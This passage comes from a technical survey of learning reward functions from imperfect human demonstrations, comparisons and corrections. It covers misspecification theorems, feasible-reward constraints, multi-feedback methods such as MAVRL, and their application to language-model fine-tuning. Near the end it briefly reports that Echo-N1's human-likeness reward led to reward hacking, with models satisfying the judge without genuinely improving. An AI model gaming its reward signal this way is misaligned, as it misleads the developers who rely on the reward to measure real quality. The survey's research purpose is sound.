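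This last result is less serious than a STARC distance of 1 suggests, since an agent that follows the wrong ranking in the example loses only 0.01 points. The distance is 1 because it measures the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, which is also 0.01. The loss from an error in the discount factor or the dynamics has no such limit, because it grows with the size of the cancelling rewards.

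These theorems all describe the worst case, so a single pair of rewards can break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the learner to a set of likely rewards could avoid some of these problems, but this helps only if the set contains the true reward.

### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by parameters θ, such as the position of a landing pad, and the learner chooses the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed policy. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They measure the error in the model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the expert's actions, of the log of the ratio of an action's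 probability under the expert's policy to its probability under the assumed one.

In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of the expert can cause a large error in the learned reward parameters. For any continuous-action task, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is an expert whose policy is as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the parameters learned from those actions is more than half of the largest possible.

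In their example, an expert picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers get more reward when θ is near 0, and high numbers get more when θ is near 1. If the expert picks 0.9, the engineer infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the expert favours numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly affects the KL divergence, but it makes a choice of 0.9 strong evidence that θ is near 0.

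Hong and colleagues consider such experts unlikely, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions in the data. They rule them out with a condition called strong log-concavity. As the parameters vary, the log-probability of any given action must form a single hill whose curvature is at least some constant c > 0. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

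$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where π* is the expert's policy, π̃ is the assumed one and the average on the right covers the states that the expert visits. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the expected error in the reward.

The limit can still be high. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 chooses between two options, and the only parameter is the better option's lead in reward. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. It falls from 0.25 when the options are equal to 0.018 when one leads by 4 points. If leads of up to 4 points are possible, the multiplier 2/c is about 113. The guarantee is therefore weakest for experts who rarely make mistakes.

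Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from particular biases. If the expert uses a discount factor of γ* and the engineer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*\rvert,$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward. With four actions and rewards of up to 1, discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 give a limit of 0.33. Factors of 0.94 and 0.95 give a limit of 27, which is useless. An engineer who assumed that the expert chose among the four actions at random could never have a divergence above 1.39.

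Their experiments were more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated demonstrator either underestimated how often moves go astray or cared too little about later rewards. The unknown parameter was the reward at the goal, and the error in its estimate grew less than proportionally with the divergence. Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, when the demonstrator misjudged the engines' power or was still learning to play.

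Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed policy from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. This shows that a partly correct model can help, but not that an engineer could find a good model independently, because the improved models already contained the policy they were meant to approximate.

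### Why the two conclusions differ

Both sets of theorems can be true because they make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate allow for every reward that fits. In the side-room example, an engineer who knows that only the direct route can earn points has one number to learn, and the expert's choices give the correct value, 5, whether the discount factor is 0.94 or 0.95. The wrong discount factor causes an error only if the learned reward can include large amounts that cancel under it.

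Skalse and Abate also measure errors differently from Hong and colleagues, who use the distance between parameters. They object that this distance can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for an action are close together but lead to opposite behaviour, while rewards of 1 and 100 lead to the same behaviour despite being far apart. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds in practice. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

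Learning the position of a landing pad is close to the setting of the positive theorem, while training a neural network that can assign any reward to any step is closer to the setting of the negative ones. Penalizing large rewards may keep the network away from the worst cases, but none of the theorems guarantees this.

### The rationality coefficient

An incorrect β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's framework because the learner can compensate by scaling all its rewards up or down. But learners often can't rescale their rewards this way, because the candidate rewards have a fixed size or the data come from several kinds of feedback.

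Suppose an engineer knows that the delivery robot's owner is choosing between the dry route, which returns 5, and the route over the rug, which returns 1 if the owner dislikes mud and 7 otherwise. The owner does dislike mud but steers poorly, with β = 0.25, and in five runs takes the dry route three times and the rug route twice. An owner like this would produce that split 28 per cent of the time.

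| Assumed β | What the five runs suggest |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Odds of 1.1 to 1 that the owner dislikes mud |
| 0.25 (correct) | Odds of 1.4 to 1 that the owner dislikes mud |
| 1 | Odds of 4.3 to 1 that the owner does not |
| 3 | Odds of about 400 to 1 that the owner does not |

An engineer who underestimates β learns too little from the data but still favors the right reward, whereas overestimating β means treating the expert's mistakes as deliberate choices and becoming confident in the wrong reward.

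Ghosal and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2023), found this asymmetry in simulations. Overestimating people's rationality could severely damage the learned reward. Fitting β to data from people led to better learned rewards, even when their mistakes were systematic and didn't follow the Boltzmann formula. An engineer can fit β using a practice task whose reward is known.

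They also found that demonstrations often contain more information than comparisons, but that comparisons became more informative when people acted very suboptimally, even with the same β for both. One likely reason is that a nearly random demonstrator seldom reaches the part of the task the engineer needs to learn about. If only one of a hundred possible routes crosses the rug, most random demonstrations contain little information about mud, but an engineer can include that route in every comparison.

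### The wrong set of alternatives

The Boltzmann formula also needs a list of the options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors in this list and finds that some neither help nor harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should. Skalse and Abate describe such errors as catastrophic in some cases.

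Suppose the delivery robot's owner doesn't know about the dry route and chooses the wall, which returns 3, over the rug, which returns 1. The engineer wonders whether the owner also values staying near the wall, which would add 4 to the wall route's return. With β = 1 and the correct list of two routes, the choice favours this extra value by odds of only 1.13 to 1. If the engineer wrongly includes the dry route among the owner's options, the odds become 7.5 to 1. After three such demonstrations, the odds are about 420 to 1 with the wrong list and 1.5 to 1 with the correct one.

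Leaving out an option the owner considered is often less harmful than assuming the owner rejected an option they never had. If the owner knows all three routes and picks the dry one, an engineer who lists only the dry route and the rug still learns correctly that the dry route is better than the rug, but learns nothing about the wall. The more harmful mistake happens, for example, when an expert lacks the skill to take the best option and the engineer assumes they rejected it.

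More demonstrations don't correct this mistake, because each one supports the same false conclusion. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, since the engineer chooses both options and shows them to the person.

### Limits on how far each demonstrator falls short

Kim and colleagues' method needs only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, so they do not have to specify how people make mistakes. This limit is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a weaker one than a full model of the planner.

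Let d<sub>k</sub>(s, a) be the discounted share of the time that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. The demonstrator's average reward is then r·d<sub>k</sub>, the sum of r(s, a)d<sub>k</sub>(s, a) over all states and actions. If the declared limit is ε<sub>k</sub>, the reward has to satisfy

$$\max_d\, r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k,$$

where the maximum covers every possible policy. Kim and colleagues turn this into linear constraints by adding a value v(s) for each state. They require that

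$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)] - r\cdot d_k \le \varepsilon_k$$

for every state, action and demonstrator. The first condition makes v at least as high as the value of any policy, and the second keeps the demonstrator within ε<sub>k</sub> of it. Because every condition is linear in r and v, a standard linear program can search the rewards that satisfy all of them, which Kim and colleagues call the *feasible reward set*. They scale the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, so that a limit such as 0.1 has a fixed meaning.

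For example, suppose the true rewards for options A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator picks A and B equally often, and another picks A and C equally often. Each falls short of the optimum by 0.5, and the engineer declares 0.5 as the limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. The first demonstrator's constraint allows a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others. But under that reward the second demonstrator, who never picks B, would fall short by 1, so the second constraint excludes it. The first constraint likewise excludes a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others.

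They don't exclude equal rewards for all three options, because no behaviour then falls short. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that gives the largest gap between what the average demonstrator earns and what a poor baseline, such as random behaviour, earns. In the example, the demonstrators on average pick A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, while random behaviour picks each option a third of the time. The gap is largest when A has all the reward, which is the true reward.

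Favouring the most common option would also have worked here, but it fails when bad demonstrators outnumber good ones. Kim and colleagues prove this with two options, where one demonstrator nearly always picks the better option and many others always pick the worse one. With enough bad demonstrators, maximum-entropy IRL ranks the worse option higher. Under the constraints, the bad demonstrators have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, but the good demonstrator's small limit means the worse option can rank at most slightly above the better one.

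Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward still in the set would put the new demonstrator over the declared limit. The demonstrators don't all have to be good, as long as each seriously wrong reward puts at least one of them over the limit.

### Twenty demonstrators and twenty portals

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that an agent can enter to jump elsewhere. In one test, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and otherwise took the best route without portals. In another, successive demonstrators were more skilled, from the first, who knew one portal, to the twentieth, who knew them all. Each demonstrator provided 100 runs of 40 steps, and every declared limit was 0.1. The table gives the average *suboptimality* of the learned reward over 20 random maps. Suboptimality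 is how far the truly best policy falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward.

| What the demonstrators know | Constraints, 1 demonstrator | Constraints, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Increasing numbers of portals | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |

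When each demonstrator knew only one portal, maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved with more data. For any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past it, so the most likely explanation under its model was that entering the portal was a bad idea. The constraints preserved the evidence from the one demonstrator who entered.

The measure is incomplete because a constant reward has zero suboptimality. The comparison with a baseline is meant to rule out such rewards, but Kim and colleagues don't report how well a new agent trained on the learned rewards would perform.

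They also applied the idea to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The team trained the model to score answers by their advantage, then checked whether it scored the correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool.

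The constraint method picked the correct answer in 70.2 per cent of cases on average, rising from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues say this is because it fitted the demonstrators' combined behaviour, which was mostly wrong.

The comparison favours the constraint method, because that method also received a baseline in which every tool name was "unknown". Maximising the gap between the demonstrations and this baseline lowers the score of the exact mistake the demonstrators made. Real demonstrators make less uniform mistakes, and an engineer would rarely have such a precise example of them. The team also only scored finished answers and didn't train a model to produce better ones.

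The main practical difficulty is knowing the limits. In the example with options A, B and C, setting a limit of 0.1 instead of 0.5 would exclude the true reward, while a limit of 1 would exclude nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This requires a way to judge performance, which the engineer may have lacked in the first place.

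### Ranked demonstrations

An engineer who can't say how far each demonstration falls short may still be able to rank them. T-REX (Brown et al., 2019) trains a reward model on such rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula. If three demonstrations move a robot forward by 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the longer distances rank higher, a reward for moving forward explains the order. An agent trained on that reward may go 10 metres, further than in any demonstration. If a method only maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, its objective doesn't favour 10 metres over 3.

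Rankings and limits suit different situations. A ranking needs no numbers, but some demonstrations must be better than others. If two demonstrators are equally good but know different portals, a ranking can't use that difference, because neither ranks above the other. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of their results for the grid for this reason and because it performed worse than both other methods.

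They also prove that a ranking method can learn the wrong reward from correct rankings. In their example, one demonstrator always picks the best of three options, two usually pick the second, and one always picks the third. The rankings place each of the first three demonstrators above the last. The total reward is fixed at 1, and two of the three comparisons favour the second option, so the method assigns all the reward to that option.

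This failure depends on which comparisons are missing. If the rankings also place the best demonstrator above the two middling ones, the same calculation gives all the reward to the best option. With many demonstrators of different skills, someone would have to supply those extra judgements. D-REX, a later method, generates the rankings automatically by training a policy to copy the demonstrations and adding increasing amounts of noise to it. It assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse, which is reasonable when the copied policy is fairly good. The assumption is less reasonable when the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, because noise may then occasionally lead to a better action.

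Kim and colleagues' framework can also include rankings. If one demonstrator is known to beat another by at least some margin, that adds a linear constraint on the reward. The constraint excludes rewards that are the same everywhere, which would satisfy any limit on how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal.

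## Learning one reward from several kinds of feedback

Two kinds of feedback can determine a reward that neither determines alone. In the wait-or-grab task, suppose a judge compares one-step clips of waiting and grabbing and counts only the rewards in the clips. With enough answers, an engineer learns that grabbing earns 4 points more than waiting, but learns nothing about collecting. The engineer can learn from a maximum-entropy expert's choices that waiting and then collecting earns 6 points more in total than grabbing.

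| Rewards for waiting, grabbing and collecting | Fit the judge's answers? | Fit the expert's choices? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 6 | No | Yes |
| 0, 4, 10 (true) | Yes | Yes |

Together, the two sources show that collecting earns 10 points. The engineer could still add the same amount to the rewards for waiting and grabbing without changing what an agent does.

### When a second source adds information

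Skalse and colleagues call two sources of data *incomparable* if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other can't. They prove that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either one alone, because the combined data distinguish every pair of rewards that at least one source distinguishes.

The example meets this condition only because the judge saw nothing but one-step clips from the start. Unlimited noisy comparisons of segments of every length would be enough to determine all the rewards, so demonstrations from the same environment would add nothing. Skalse and colleagues note that most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same. For example, neither a Boltzmann-rational nor a maximum-entropy expert's demonstrations can distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so combining them doesn't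 resolve that ambiguity.

They suggest collecting data in several environments instead. On the wet floor, the robot reaches the desk half the time and otherwise hits a wall, so an expert's choices can show only that crossing is worth 5 points on average. Suppose the floor then dries enough for the robot to succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the expert's choices show that crossing is now worth 5.6 points. Only rewards of 8 for the desk and 2 for the wall fit both averages.

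*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* turns this idea into an algorithm. It first selects environments that constrain the reward in different ways, then selects informative feedback that takes little effort to give within each. The rewards learned this way led to much lower regret in new environments than rewards learned from the same amount of uniformly chosen feedback. But the algorithm plans lessons for a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding out what someone wants.

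When data is limited, a second kind of feedback can help even if it would be redundant with enough data, because one demonstration can give as much information as many comparisons and the two kinds may contain different errors.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

The early methods mostly used demonstrations as a starting point. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used them to narrow the range of plausible rewards before asking for comparisons, because a choice between two options gives little information about a reward with many parameters. In simulations, this approach needed far fewer comparisons than a standard method without demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also starts by using demonstrations to form a probability distribution over rewards. It then picks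 the comparisons that would narrow the distribution most, accounting for how well the person can answer them.

Demonstrations can also help train an agent without being used to infer the reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent to copy human play in nine video games. An annotator then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds from the agent's play, and the team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the agent further. The annotator was usually a program with access to the game's score, but in some experiments it was a person.

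In the main version, the reward model didn't train on the demonstrations. They helped by taking the agent to parts of the game where there was something worth judging. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. The combined method beat copying the demonstrations in seven of the nine games and exceeded human performance in two. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

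A poor demonstrator can still hold back the agent in this design, because training keeps pushing the agent towards the expert's actions. In the driving game Enduro, demonstrations made the results worse, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to the expert's relatively poor play.

Another version also ranked clips from the demonstrations above clips from the agent's first attempts, without human input. The learned reward then depends on the ratio between the expert's policy and the policy of an agent already trained to copy the expert, so these rankings mainly provide information about what the agent failed to copy. They helped in Private Eye, where using comparisons without them seriously damaged performance.

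### One loss for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Mehta and Losey train a single reward model for a robot arm on all three kinds of feedback by adding up three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{demonstrations}} + L_{\text{corrections}} + L_{\text{comparisons}}.$$

Each term is the pairwise loss. The program makes copies of each demonstration, bends them slightly at random, and ranks the original above them. It ranks a correction above both the robot's original movement and bent copies of the correction. Comparisons need no artificial alternatives. The reward model is a neural network, so nobody has to specify in advance which features might matter.

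The loss treats each demonstration or correction as better than any small deviation from it. If the owner of a delivery robot steers it along the wall, the loss ranks that path above every nearby one, including those that lead towards a better route. How much each kind of feedback counts depends on how many pairs the program generates from it, which the loss doesn't determine. Mehta and Losey chose to give the three kinds equal importance.

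In a simulation, 15 artificial teachers each gave a robot six pieces of feedback. Regret was lower with two pieces of each of the three kinds than with six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Among the tests that left out at least one kind, those with corrections alone or with corrections and demonstrations did better than the others. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, because the teacher gave all the demonstrations at once but gave each correction after seeing what the robot had learned so far.

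They then asked 15 people to teach a real arm, with five people on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used four methods, with six interactions per method. The combined method had lower regret than AIRL and the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues on all three tasks. It also had significantly lower regret than direct copying of the person's actions on the task of keeping away from the person, but the difference was not significant on the other two tasks.

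Participants rated the combined method as the best learner. They also preferred it to AIRL and the Atari method for future use, but their preference for it over copying wasn't significant. Speed may explain part of this preference, because teaching took about 10 minutes with the combined method and with copying, but more than 15 with the other two. The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so the study with people doesn't show how much of the improvement came from combining feedback.

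### A separate formula for each kind of feedback

*MAVRL* avoids turning demonstrations into artificial comparisons. It treats each kind of feedback as evidence about one hidden reward R, with its own formula for how likely that feedback would be if R were the true reward. Multiplying these likelihoods by a prior gives a shared probability distribution over rewards:

$$p(R\mid D)\;\propto\; p(R)\,\prod_m p(D_m\mid R),$$

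where D<sub>m</sub> is the feedback of kind m.

| Feedback | What its probability depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The returns of the two segments | Bradley–Terry |
| Rating | The return of one segment | The chance that the return plus random error falls between two cutpoints |
| Demonstration | The optimal action values, Q* | Boltzmann-rational choice at every step |
| Stop | How far recent actions fell short in Q* | A chance of stopping that rises with the shortfall |

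A *stop* is the moment when a supervisor interrupts the learner. If Δ<sub>k</sub> is the shortfall of the action at step k, the chance of a stop at step t, given none before, is

$$h_t = 1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\Delta_k\Big).$$

Here λ sets how strict the supervisor is, and ρ sets how long mistakes count. If both are 0.1 and the delivery robot loses 4 points by setting off towards the rug, the supervisor has a 33 per cent chance of stopping it at that step. If the robot makes no further mistake, the chance at the next step is only 4 per cent. The experiments used this value of ρ, so their simulated supervisors reacted almost entirely to the latest action.

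Computing the distribution over rewards exactly is too slow for large tasks. MAVRL approximates it with a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. A second network estimates the action values that demonstrations and stops require, and training keeps the two consistent by pulling each reward towards

$$Q(s,a)-\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where a′ is the next action in the recorded behaviour. When an expert waits for 10 points instead of grabbing 4, the 6-point gap can therefore go into the action values without becoming a difference between the rewards for the two actions, as it does under the pairwise loss on single steps.

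The consistency term is exact only if the next action, a′, was optimal. If it wasn't, this expression, computed with the true Q*, exceeds the reward by the discounted value lost by taking a′ instead of the best action. This matters in the grid worlds, where the comparisons and ratings came from learners that moved randomly.

### What combining the feedback achieved

The team tested MAVRL in three grid worlds and three control tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Each grid had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. LunarLander had 32 demonstrations and 256 each of comparisons, ratings and stops. The table gives average returns over ten runs, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

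| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

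Using all four kinds of feedback worked best in every grid. Averaging separately trained reward models did much worse, scoring 54.9 in the cliff grid and 47.3 in the trap grid.

LunarLander is the main exception. An agent trained on the reward learned from demonstrations beat one trained on the true reward, and adding comparisons lowered its score from 115.7 to 75.6. The paper doesn't explain why demonstrations did so well, but a reward learned from an expert may give credit for progress immediately, which can make training easier.

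The EPIC distances, which ignore potential shaping, show how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones in the grids.

| Grid | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| Sparse reward | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.413 | 0.383 |
| Trap | 0.627 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.719 | 0.520 |

Among the single kinds of feedback, demonstrations had the largest distance in the cliff grid and the second largest in the other two. In the trap grid, the reward learned from one demonstration had a distance of 0.708, which corresponds to a correlation of about zero with the true reward, even after removing shaping. Maps of the learned rewards suggest that this is because demonstrations left the model uncertain about the reward almost everywhere except along the expert's path. Comparisons covered more of the grid,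 and ratings reliably identified the goal. Combining all four kinds of feedback reduced the distance to 0.520, which still corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.46.

The combined rewards also held up better when the team made moves in the cliff and trap grids less reliable and trained new agents without updating the rewards. In LunarLander with stronger gravity and wind, the combined rewards and those learned from demonstrations both worked much better than copying the expert.

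The version with all four kinds had more feedback than any single kind, so the team repeated the test with the total amount fixed. In the grids, with 64 pieces of feedback, much of the advantage disappeared. Using all four kinds scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 in the cliff, sparse and trap grids, compared with 59.0, 70.0 and 74.5 for comparisons alone. Demonstrations with ratings worked best in the first two, scoring 99.1 and 88.2. So adding a second kind of feedback can help more than adding more of the first, but splitting a small amount across four kinds can be worse than using one.

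Even these results depended on information that an engineer wouldn't have, because the program chose the budget split and training settings by checking how well the resulting agents did on the true reward.

### Misjudging how reliable the feedback is

The team simulated all the feedback with the same kinds of formulas that MAVRL assumes. To test what happens when these assumptions are wrong, they made one kind of feedback much less reliable, or the supervisor much less ready to stop the learner, than MAVRL assumed. The table gives the returns with all four kinds of feedback.

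| Feedback the model misjudged | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The other feedback made up for errors about comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for errors about demonstrations. In the cliff and sparse grids, misjudging only the demonstrator did about as much damage as misjudging everything. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten runs. The standard error of 16.7 for the sparse grid is what five complete successes and five complete failures would give.

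These errors were extreme. The comparisons were almost coin tosses, with a rationality coefficient of 0.01 where the model assumed 5. The demonstrator's coefficient was 0.1 where the model assumed 10. If one action is a point better than another, this demonstrator prefers it by odds of only 1.1 to 1, but the model assumes odds of 22,000 to 1 and so treats nearly every random move as deliberate. Demonstrations may have done more damage than comparisons because random answers to 64 comparisons tend to contradict one another, while a single demonstration has no other to contradict it. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

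Misread demonstrations can outweigh comparisons. Suppose an engineer overestimates the rationality of the delivery robot's owner and, after five badly steered runs, favours the wrong reward by 400 to 1. Suppose also that the owner compares routes as a judge with a known β of 1. Each time they prefer the dry route to the rug route, the odds shift by a factor of about 8 towards the correct reward, so three such answers bring the odds back to roughly even. After 50 runs with the same proportion of mistakes, it would take 29 answers.

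MAVRL can in principle estimate the noise levels along with the reward, as engineers do when they fit β to people's behaviour, but these experiments kept the noise levels fixed. The team also didn't model corrections. They point out that adding a kind of feedback requires only a formula for its probability, but corrections would need an assumption about whether the person chose the best behaviour available, the best nearby or just an improvement. MAVRL also hasn't been tested on feedback from real people, with their biases and inconsistencies.

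### Asking for the missing demonstrations

A robot can also combine demonstrations given under different instructions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee while concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to pay attention to it.

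Their model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where φ<sub>i</sub>(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θ<sub>i</sub> is how much the person cares about it and β<sub>i</sub> is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The demonstrations reveal only the product β<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>. A weight of 2 with a coefficient of 0.1 leads to the same behaviour as a weight of 0.2 with a coefficient of 1.

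The method, called ASQ, identifies features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When learning the reward, ASQ assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones. It does the reverse for the other features.

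In simulations that started with ten demonstrations and added up to five more, targeted requests generally recovered the reward faster than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. They measured how the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the range between the worst and best trajectories.

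| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |

Naming the feature differed from the other two conditions by a statistically significant amount, but the differences depended heavily on the weighting. Without it, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But the weighting isn't justified when the robot gives no guidance, because the robot then has no information about what the person focused on. Naming the feature helped mainly by indicating how the learner should interpret the new demonstrations.

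The robot always named the correct feature, so this study didn't test whether ASQ can find missing features in people's own demonstrations. Naming a feature didn't significantly reduce the workload participants reported, and only five of the 12 preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot's current behaviour first, and two preferred no guidance.

Participants could also misunderstand the request. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, which put the arm closer to the laptop than it had been without the request.

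## Demonstrations and edits in the training of language models

Suppose a delivery company wants a language model to answer customers who ask why their parcel is late. An employee can write a good reply from scratch, which is a demonstration, or improve the model's draft, which is a correction. A reward model can learn about good replies from either text, but the text also reflects the writer's habits and limits.

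### What carries over from robots

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the next state is always known, because it is the old text with the new token added. The reward usually comes only at the end, so they treat the whole answer as a single action.

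This simplification removes several of the problems that arise with robots. An engineer can't be wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, and the reward of an answer differs from its advantage only by a constant for each prompt. That constant does little harm, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. The simplification fails if the engineer scores individual tokens, or if an answer affects the rest of a conversation.

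Writers may also lack the skill to give the best answer, like the demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' arithmetic test, who each knew only one tool. Scale is another difficulty. The delivery robot had three sensible routes to the desk, but a reply about a late parcel has millions of acceptable wordings, and any one writer uses very few of them.

Language models usually learn from written answers through *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. This trains the model to imitate the writers without using a reward.

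### Human text against model text

To learn a reward instead, an engineer can train a reward model to rank each human answer y to a prompt x above the language model's own answer. The reward that fits best is then the log ratio from Ma and colleagues' theorem:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\log p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)+c(x).$$

An answer's quality therefore counts only to the extent that people and the model differ in quality.

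Suppose staff give the right delivery date in 90 per cent of their replies and the model does in 80 per cent. The model also ends half its replies with "I hope this helps!", which staff write in 1 per cent of theirs. If the two traits are independent, the formula gives each a separate value.

| State of the model | Reward for giving the right date | Reward for leaving out the phrase |
|---|---|---|
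| At the start | 0.81 | 4.60 |
| Uses the phrase as rarely as staff do | 0.81 | 0 |
| Also gives the right date 95 per cent of the time | −0.75 | 0 |

At first, a reply with the wrong date and no stock phrase scores 3.8 points more than one with the right date and the phrase. Retraining the reward model after the language model stops using the phrase leaves only the difference in accuracy between the language model and the staff. But once the language model is more accurate than the staff, a wrong date suggests that a human wrote the reply, so the reward model scores it higher. This becomes more common as models surpass the people who write their training data.

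Researchers have encountered the first problem in practice. *Echo-N1* (2025) defines a reward of 1 for text that a judge considers more likely to be written by a human than by a machine. Training on such a reward led to severe reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the judge without improving in the intended way.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built the log ratio into a training method called SPIN, which needs no separate reward model. The current model p<sub>t</sub> first answers the prompts in a dataset of demonstrations. A copy of it then trains to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, using the pairwise loss with the reward

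$$\hat r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)},$$

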